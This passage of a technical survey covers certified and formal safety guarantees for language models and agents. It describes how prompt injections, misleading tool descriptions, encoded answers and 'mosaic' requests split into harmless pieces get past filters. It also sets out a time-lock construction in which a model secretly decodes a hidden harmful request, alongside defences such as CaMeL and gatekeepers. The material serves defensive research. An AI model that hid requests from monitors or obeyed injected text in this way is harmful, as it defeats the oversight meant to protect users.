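The persistence condition must hold for every safe state and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled pairs of states and messages in each mode, then take the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The interval accounts for sampling error, but it describes the average result for random edits, and an attacker will choose the worst edit.

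If each character in a 50-character message can be replaced with any of 94 others, there are about 16 quadrillion ways to change exactly five characters. If one in a million of these versions works as a jailbreak, 100 random samples have a 0.01% chance of including one, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

The estimates of safety within modes are weaker still, because they are the observed share of safe answers, with no allowance for sampling error. Liu and colleagues calculated their "certified" figures by putting average results into a formula that requires worst-case values. The figures may be useful for comparing models under random typing errors, but they do not guarantee safety against an attacker.

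More samples would not fix this, because they would only measure the average more precisely. The earlier smoothing certificates avoid this problem by using a theorem that links the results on random copies to every change within the radius. MTCR would need such a theorem for each turn.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Another kind of certificate bounds how often a model gives bad answers but does not cover the worst case. To produce one, researchers define a probability distribution over prompts, sample from it at random and compute a confidence interval for the share of prompts that produce a bad answer. For example, if 300 random prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to measure how often models treat demographic groups differently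 when a random prefix precedes the same question, and describes its certificates as covering average behaviour.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to conversations. They link questions with similar meanings in a network and draw sequences of questions from it. In one version, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused. For one of the distributions they drew sequences from, the worst model they tested had at least a 70% probability of giving a catastrophic answer, with 95% confidence. They argue that a yes-or-no guarantee would be useless for comparing models, because a large enough set of possible conversations will always include one that produces a catastrophic answer.

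These certificates are better at proving danger than safety. If random conversations succeed 70% of the time, an attacker can do at least as well by drawing from the same distribution. But an attacker may still find a conversation that always works even when random ones succeed less than 1% of the time.

Other methods fix the prompt and estimate the probability of a bad answer. Plain sampling is poor at this when bad answers are rare, because a sample without any gives a lower bound of zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead steer the search towards harmful answers, then add up the original model's probabilities for the ones they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly. It can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed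 other harmful answers.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model gives a safe answer. Their program builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. If the finished answers that pass a safety check have a total probability of 70%, those that fail have 15%, and the remaining 15% is unresolved, the probability of a safe answer is between 70% and 85%. The program doesn't rely on sampling, so these bounds are certain for that model, prompt and check.

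The latest version covers five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and its method takes about two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer is below 90%. In a test of toxic language with 300 prompts, Qwen3-4B was provably risky on 54 and provably safe on 142, while Gemma-3-12B was provably risky on 281 and provably safe on one. They also certified whole distributions of prompts by sampling from them at random. For every model, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky, with 95% confidence.

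These answers were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the number of likely continuations grows quickly with length. The method also needs the probability of each possible next token, so outsiders can't use it on closed models that don't reveal these probabilities. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and calculate bounds only for the answer that follows. In a coding test with two such models, when the draft code in the reasoning had passed the security check, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

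All of these methods depend on the judge or check that labels the answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calculates upper limits on how often a judge errs, using its training errors and the compressed size of the weights that training added. For judges trained with LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by adding a small set of weights, every limit was too weak to be informative. Even a good limit would apply only to the average error rate on similar examples, and would not cover answers an attacker chose to fool the judge.

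### What agents add

Agents take far more steps than most conversations. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. For a task of 1,000 actions to have a 90% chance of being safe throughout, each action must be safe with about 99.99% probability. Certifying this with 99.9% confidence takes about 66,000 samples per action, with no failures. If each sample costs as much as the long answer above, certifying the task costs about $5.5 million. Even then, an average of one in the 1,000 certificates could be false.

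Agents also read long documents. One pass over 100,000 tokens costs 10 cents with the small detector and 80 cents with Fable 5.2, so 10,000 noisy copies cost $1,000 or $8,000 before the model writes anything. As Oz explains, an agent resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the total input grows with the square of the session's length. Reusing stored input normally lowers the cost, but a model can reuse it only up to the first token that differs, and noise changes tokens early in the text.

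A guarantee against two changed tokens offers little protection when an attacker controls a whole web page. Erase-and-check, which covers longer additions, doesn't fit this threat either. It looks for a harmful request accompanied by added text, but in a prompt injection the added text is the harmful part. A certificate would have to show that the page can't make the agent take a harmful action, while still letting the agent use the information on it.

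Attackers can also write the descriptions of tools that an agent chooses from. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added misleading tools to a collection, with labels such as "official" or names almost identical to those of real tools. The probability that the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds was at most about 20%, with 95% confidence, or about 85% per round if the rounds were independent. This was partly because the search step often failed to offer the agent a suitable tool, but even when it always did, the upper bound on this probability stayed below 50%. The models had 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.

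Yeon and colleagues count a run as failed after a single wrong choice, because some actions can't be undone. A chatbot can discard an answer that fails a check, but an agent can't take back an email or a payment, so the check has to come before the action. Smoothing a whole task would also mean running it thousands of times, and those runs would need a simulated environment so that they don't send real emails or move real money.

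Even if an action is proven safe against each of two errors separately, it may not be safe when both occur. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check and 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions check. The score is labelled as coming from a credit check, but the label could be wrong, and the score could be out of date and off by up to 0.10. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below the credit limit. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is still below the sanctions limit. But if both are wrong, the score could be as high as 0.56, which is above the sanctions limit and would make the approval unsafe.

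They solve this by checking every possible source together with the full range of scores. This is feasible because the records are small. If one label is wrong, there are only 8 to 18 possible versions of the labels. The certificate covers the decision to allow an action but doesn't account for the free text the agent reads. Delattre and colleagues consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier that reads an agent's whole transcript.

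## Attacks without limits and harm without a definition

Certification needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a rule for recognising a bad result. Both are easy to state for image classifiers. For jailbreaks, researchers have to invent the limit, and they usually use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful.

### Distance and meaning

A certificate for a picture proves that the classifier's label stays the same under any change within a set limit. That is only desirable if the correct label stays the same too, so the limit has to be too small to allow a cat to be turned into a dog. Real attackers can make larger changes. But a classifier that fails under invisible changes is not robust, so the limit gives researchers a minimum test and a way to compare defenses.

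Jailbreaks have no comparable starting point, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, whereas a rule against giving instructions for building explosives applies to every prompt. A jailbreak succeeds if it gets those instructions, however far the prompt is from some original request, and even if there was no original request.

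The number of changed words is also a poor guide to changes in meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Which technique opens doors without keys?" mean the same thing but differ in all six words. "How do I prevent a burglary?" and "How do I commit a burglary?" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A certificate for up to two changed words would not cover the first pair, and it would require the same verdict on both questions in the second.

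### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful attack. In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues use a function called Judge, which takes the model's answer and the harmful request and returns true or false. This leaves the meaning of "harmful" to the judge, usually another language model. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. People without expertise also struggle, because they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

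It is equally unclear which prompts should count as attacks. A prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Attackers may also change the model itself. Someone who retrains an open language model to stop refusing gets the harmful information, whereas retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would be a pointless attack.

The problems are harder to solve because harm has no formula. An attacker of an image classifier can follow the gradient of the loss, but attack programs for language models usually optimize a substitute goal, such as making the answer begin with an agreement to help, and must search over discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues say that the best attacks therefore often come from people, which leaves defenders without a reliable automatic test. The results of Nasr and colleagues against Spotlighting show that automatic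 search is stronger than this suggests, but a stronger attack still doesn't provide the definition of harm that a proof would need.

Evaluation is difficult partly because defenses and tests can share blind spots. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. A defense can also look safe by refusing all requests, so testers have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Developers of closed models often update them without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

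Rando and colleagues discuss four objections. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could still define toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain content, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same content can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

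The other two objections are practical. The first is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that safeguards help users, but worry that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly. The second is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The researchers accept that average-case safety may be improving, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

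They advise separating two kinds of research. Work on real-world security can demonstrate dangerous attacks without a precise definition of harm, while scientific work should study small, formal problems where progress can be measured. Certificates for a few changed tokens belong to the second kind.

### Certificates for inputs that are already under attack

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticise certificates even where distance is a sensible measure. They point out that the certified radius is only a safe distance from the nearest input with a different label, though papers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. They add that the input being certified may already be an adversarial example.

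Suppose a classifier places pictures on a line and labels them "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it. An attacker moves a cat picture from −0.3 to 0.5. The classifier now labels it "dog" and can certify that label with a radius of 0.5, as it would for an unaltered dog picture at the same point. Researchers testing the classifier would count this as an error because they know the correct label, but a deployed system doesn't have that label. Nobody can tell from the certificate alone whether someone has attacked the picture.

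Publishing certificates can also help attackers, because a certificate shows them a region they needn't search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Their larger worry is "security theater", in which people hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They consider the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They don't test this prediction about how people behave.

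### The defense of small distances

Mangal and colleagues defended certificates for small distances in 2023, before either of these position papers. They argued that a model must at least resist small changes to be used where safety matters. The methods can also extend to some larger changes, such as a slight rotation, which alters almost every pixel. Researchers can describe the rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles.

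They also argue that certification ends the cycle of attack and defense, provided the attacker stays within the limit. Suppose the attacker in the example above can move a picture by at most 0.4. The cat picture at −0.3 can then reach only 0.1, where the certified radius is 0.1, so a system that requires a radius of 0.4 would discard the answer. It would accept "dog" at 0.5, because no cat picture could get there within the limit. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label can't change under these conditions. The dispute is about whether real attackers face such a limit, and attackers who use jailbreaks don't.

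Their third argument is that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They assume that pictures with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, where ε is the radius to certify. Subtracting a picture's distance to the nearest cat from its distance to the nearest dog then gives a perfect classifier. For any cat, the result is at least 2ε. Moving the picture by r changes each distance by at most r, so the result stays positive as long as r is below ε. This proves that an accurate and certifiable function exists, but computing it would require every possible picture of a cat or dog. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may need much more capacity to approximate it, and the Lipschitz networks trained so far are far less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary classifiers.

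The argument also requires that a permitted change never alters the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to people and found that even changes within 8/255 sometimes do alter it. For text, the assumption fails outright. The two questions about burglary differ by one word, so no classifier can label both correctly and also certify both against a one-word change. A safety detector could certify only its harmful verdicts, but to certify its verdict on the harmful question, it would have to flag the harmless one too.

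### Certificates for meaning

A certificate could cover all inputs with the same meaning instead of all inputs within a given distance. Someone then has to specify that set, and the proof is only useful if the set contains the attacks that people use.

Synonym lists, such as those behind SAFER's certificates, make the set explicit, but what a list includes depends on the people or programs that compile it. Swapping single words for synonyms would not turn the first question about locks into the second, because the sentences have different structures.

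Embedding distance replaces the list with a region around a sentence's embedding. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this creates an "embedding gap". Most points in such a region don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof that covers infinitely many points may still cover almost no text. Smaller regions are easier to verify but include fewer new sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes drawn around rewordings, as in the safeNLP benchmark, were easier to verify and included more new sentences. They rotated each box to fit the rewordings more closely.

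The box can still contain sentences with the wrong meaning. For the task of recognising questions about whether a chatbot is human, Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies inside the box, the proof guarantees a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues recommend having human reviewers check rewordings and reporting how often such errors occur. These checks make the set more accurate but don't show that it includes every way of asking the question.

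Language models can produce a larger variety of rewordings. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses one model to paraphrase answers and another to discard paraphrases whose meaning has changed. A safety detector should then give every remaining version the same score. This test is useful but covers only the paraphrases that the first model wrote. Those were meant to preserve "meaning and tone", whereas an attacker may deliberately use an unusual tone, a code or a story.

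Using a model to define the whole set would not solve this problem. Mangal and colleagues argue that an attacker could fool the classifier and the model that judges similarity at once, so a certificate that relies on such a judge would be unsound. Certifying the judge would help only if someone could define similarity for that proof.

### Whether any filter can be complete

Theoretical results on whether a defense could work against attackers with no limits are mostly negative, but they depend heavily on how each paper represents the model and the filter.

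Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the usual design can produce any output from some input. Each layer adds a correction to its input x, and calculates that correction from a normalised copy of x. Normalisation keeps the copy within a fixed size, so the correction f(x) has a maximum size however large x becomes. To produce a chosen output y, an attacker needs an x that satisfies

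x = y − f(x).

Because f is bounded and continuous, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x in the ball satisfies the equation. The same reasoning applies to every layer, and so to the whole network. Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

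The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the embeddings directly. Jiang and Haghtalab say the result doesn't directly apply to ordinary prompts, because chatbot users choose from a fixed list of tokens and the model writes its answer one token at a time. The theorem also doesn't show how hard the dangerous input is to find, but it does rule out a proof that no embeddings could make such a network produce a given output.

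*The Defense Trilemma*, by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot at once leave all safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The program must leave prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

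A computer has checked the proof, but the basic result has limited practical importance. In this example, a program could lower every score above 0.49 to 0.49. Every result would then be safe, and the only safe prompts it changed would be those that scored between 0.49 and 0.5. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts can stay dangerous, but only if the danger score rises steeply enough compared with how much the rewriting can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues report that two of the three models they tested met this condition.

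Text is also discrete, so the continuous theorem applies to it only indirectly. Under the version for finite sets of prompts, a complete defense must give some different prompts the same rewrite. A developer would want this if the program replaced harmful requests with a harmless one. Bhatt and colleagues exclude four common ways of protecting language models from their result: filters that reject prompts, checks on the model's output, safety training and human review.

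*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model is effective. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Someone who knows the prime factors of n can take a shortcut. For example, with n = 77 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can reduce the exponent from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. Cryptographers believe that, when n and t are large, nobody without the factors can solve the puzzle much faster than by doing every squaring.

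An attacker uses the puzzle's solution to encrypt a harmful request. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random. The resulting text reads like an ordinary prompt. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

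The weak point is the target model, which Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots don't search their prompts for hidden random numbers. The threat is more relevant if a developer doesn't trust the model, because someone could have built in such a mechanism. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attack works without the puzzle and defeats every polynomial-time filter, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

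They prove a similar result for filters that read answers, even filters with more computing time than the model. For this result they construct both the model and the definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful when it contains a message hidden behind a puzzle. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but the theorems show only that no fast filter can guarantee safety for every possible model and every definition of harm. A proof about one model could still use that model's weights.

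*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler idea. Suppose a user can ask a model to encode its answer in any reversible way, and a harmful text still counts as harmful once encoded. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the encoding must reject everything or accept everything. When the paper appeared, models often made mistakes with complicated encodings, but a model that can run programs can apply them exactly.

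The theorem allows any code, including one that turns a recipe for a poison into a weather report. A user would already have to know the recipe to design that code. General encryption methods don't require this knowledge, but their output usually looks like gibberish. A filter could block such output, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users. A filter that also checks the prompt might detect the instructions for encoding the answer.

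Glukhov and colleagues' other attack, the mosaic prompt, doesn't need a code. The attacker asks for harmless pieces, such as the separate functions of a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom, then combines them. Because each request can come in a separate conversation, even a filter that checks whole conversations would miss the attack. The researchers therefore recommend security measures such as monitoring users and controlling access.

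### Properties that have a formal definition

Several narrower properties of language models avoid the need to define harm. The table shows what a proof or an exact check can cover.

| Property | Permitted attacks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No answer contains a string on a list | any prompt | the same content in other words |
| Every answer comes from an approved list | any prompt | all other answers, including useful ones |
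| A particular answer has a probability below ε | any prompt | rewordings of that answer |
| A detector keeps its harmful verdict | a few changed or added tokens | larger rewordings and the detector's own mistakes |
| An agent uses only permitted recipients for email | any prompt | harmful messages to those recipients |

A program can enforce the first two properties by comparing text, which Glukhov and colleagues suggest for rules about form rather than meaning. The third is more surprising because it covers every possible prompt without checking each one. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) achieve it for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions.

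Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer y of N tokens, and the system compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. It accepts the answer only if the main model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected answers, it declines to reply. Since an accepted answer must pass this test and the system makes at most T attempts, the probability of giving answer y is at most

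2^(kN) × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so no jailbreak can influence it.

Suppose a medical chatbot with k = 5 and T = 1 could give a 20-token answer about tax fraud. If the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ on average, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. For an ordinary medical answer of the same length, with an average of 2⁻³ per token, the formula gives 2⁴⁰. No probability can exceed 1, so the certificate does not restrict that answer.

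The bound applies to one exact sequence of words. Limiting the probability that the model gives any 20-token answer about tax fraud requires adding the bounds for all such answers, and the total is useful only if the guide's combined probability for them is well below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Emde and colleagues can't list every forbidden answer, so they use a collection of examples and report the worst bound among them. They suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. But if the collection contains 1,000 answers, the guarantee for all of them together is up to 1,000 times weaker.

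The method also depends on a narrow subject. Emde and colleagues tested it on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the Shakespeare test, the guide had 33.7 million parameters and the main model had about two billion. A guide for a general assistant would have to cover chemistry and computer security, so it would probably also assign a fairly high likelihood to dangerous answers in those fields.

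Rules about actions can be precise even for a general-purpose agent. Rando and colleagues note that the success of a prompt injection is often easy to measure, for example by checking whether the agent sent an unauthorised email. Before the agent sends an email, a program can check each recipient against a list of authorised recipients, without knowing what the attacker wrote or judging what the message means.

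## Proofs about the system around the model

Checking an agent's email recipients against a list requires no proof about the language model that writes the emails, and it works even if an attacker completely controls the model. Several groups want to extend this idea to much larger systems by proving properties of the software, hardware and plans around the model instead of the model itself.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

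*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the most general version, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model covers the sensors, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and the specification is a ranked set of driving rules. Because the model may be wrong, the car also monitors whether the model's assumptions hold and switches to a simpler backup controller if they don't. A robustness certificate relates a classifier's inputs to its outputs, but it has no world model and so doesn't cover what happens after the classifier produces an output.

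Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Near the weak end | Near the strong end |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | a simulator that nobody can inspect | a model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | human judges' intuitions | a complete description of what people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | improvised tests | a proved limit on the probability of failure |

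They count only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. Level 8 is a search that can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered. Level 9 is a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. A "guarantee" can therefore allow some risk. The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so these guarantees weaken as steps are added, as those for conversations do.

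The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs instead of analysing its network. The AI can supply a proof with each output, and a small program, often called a gatekeeper, lets the output take effect only if the proof is valid.

An earlier paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), called this approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. Dalrymple and colleagues instead recommend it as one of several lines of research. They also list smaller uses that wouldn't need a detailed world model, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

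### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection is possible because a language model reads its user's instructions and an attacker's text as one stream of tokens. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates them by using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message:

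1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the channel but has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it.
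4. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a short piece of ordinary code, examines the labels and allows or blocks the call.

If an attacker posts "forward all files to me" in the channel, the privileged model never receives it and the program stays the same. If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the program still runs the same three steps but sends the message to the attacker. A policy that allows only trusted recipients prevents this, but it also blocks the message when the address is genuine, because the label records only that the address came from the channel.

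The design assumes that the user is honest, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. An attacker can also still fool the quarantined model, for example into returning a false summary of a web page, and the agent can show that summary to the user without breaking any policy.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels, which its designers hadn't proved always work, can fail. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. It starts with two variables, "rich" and "temp", set to true. If the balance is above the limit, it sets "temp" to false. If "temp" is still true, it then sets "rich" to false. At the end, "rich" is true exactly when the balance is above the limit. But CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes it. When the balance is above the limit, the line that changes "rich"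 never runs, so "rich" isn't marked as secret and the program can email its value to anyone.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that secret inputs can't affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. A matching theorem covers untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. The proof treats the language model as an unknown source of text, so the guarantee doesn't get weaker or require more computation as models grow. Randomized smoothing is the only certificate for a network itself that has this property, and it needs thousands of runs.

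Strict rules make some tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, untrusted data has to reach the payment tool. The new language therefore includes an explicit step, called endorsement, that marks a value as trusted. The agent has to write any endorsements into its program before it reads outside data, and each one creates an exception to the guarantee.

### What the separation costs

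Garby and colleagues tested both CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on the banking section of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The section has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran every combination three times. The table gives the results with the language model MiMo-v2.5. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
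|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL lost almost half of its usefulness when its policies were turned on. Because there were only 16 tasks, the margins of error for the runs without an attack are more than 20 points either way, but the drop under attack is too large to be chance. Randori lost much less usefulness, partly because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

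Few attacks succeeded even without policies, mainly because the planning model never sees untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program doesn't need. Across three language models, Randori failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent was following the user's instructions, so tracking the source of the data could have prevented these failures only if the system refused all such requests.

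Other accounts report a smaller loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, calls CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo "comparatively modest", and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The loss probably depends on how often tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, a different system with similar policies went from completing 15 of 21 tasks to 8, and CaMeL completed 7. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defenses, found that most can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

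CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so the agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. They convert it into a map of all its possible steps and branches, and a standard verification tool checks the map against rules about the order of steps, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval from the response team". If the program can break a rule, the tool returns the steps that break it and the privileged model tries again. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects safe programs.

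### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple directed when it began. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

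In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He writes that general models would probably soon acquire the skills the team was meant to develop, so ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

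A new programme director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce software with proofs of correctness.

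The first application is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, showed that the approach can work when its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the human effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

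The programme still covers some neural networks, mainly ones that control machinery. One technique is to find a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine, and prove that the number always falls until the machine settles into a safe state. AI can search for the function, and a much simpler program can check it. These proofs apply to controllers whose physical behaviour engineers can describe in equations, which they can't do for a chatbot's conversations.

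### What AI-written proofs change

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark says that a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of code. A person could write a specification and have an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. If the checker accepts the proof, the person could trust the program without reading either.

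Mathematics shows how far machine-checked proof has come. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

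If AI can find a proof that eluded mathematicians for 167 years, and computers can check millions of lines in a day, then stating what to prove is now a harder part of verifying software than finding and checking long proofs. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing. For this reason, Ammann expects people to focus their review on specifications and assumptions.

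People also have to trust the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes how someone used an error in Lean to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem. Reviewers soon saw the trick. The post's two writers have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Lean's checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

### Why a better prover can't rescue a fragile network

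A certificate for the panda photograph would state that no change of up to 0.007 to each pixel value alters the label. Goodfellow and colleagues found a change that does, so the statement is false. No prover, however capable, could get a proof of it accepted unless the checker had a bug.

A better prover helps only on problems that have neither a proof nor a counterexample yet. In the 2026 verification competition, a stronger prover could have solved at most 209 more problems than α,β-CROWN, which had already found a proof or a counterexample for the rest. For the best CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, settling every open case would add at most 14 percentage points to certified accuracy.

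The possible gain is larger for networks that resist attacks well but are hard to analyse. At radius 8/255, a perfect prover could in principle close most of the gap between the best certified accuracy (42%) and the best accuracy under attack (about 75%). Going beyond 75% would require training a more robust network.

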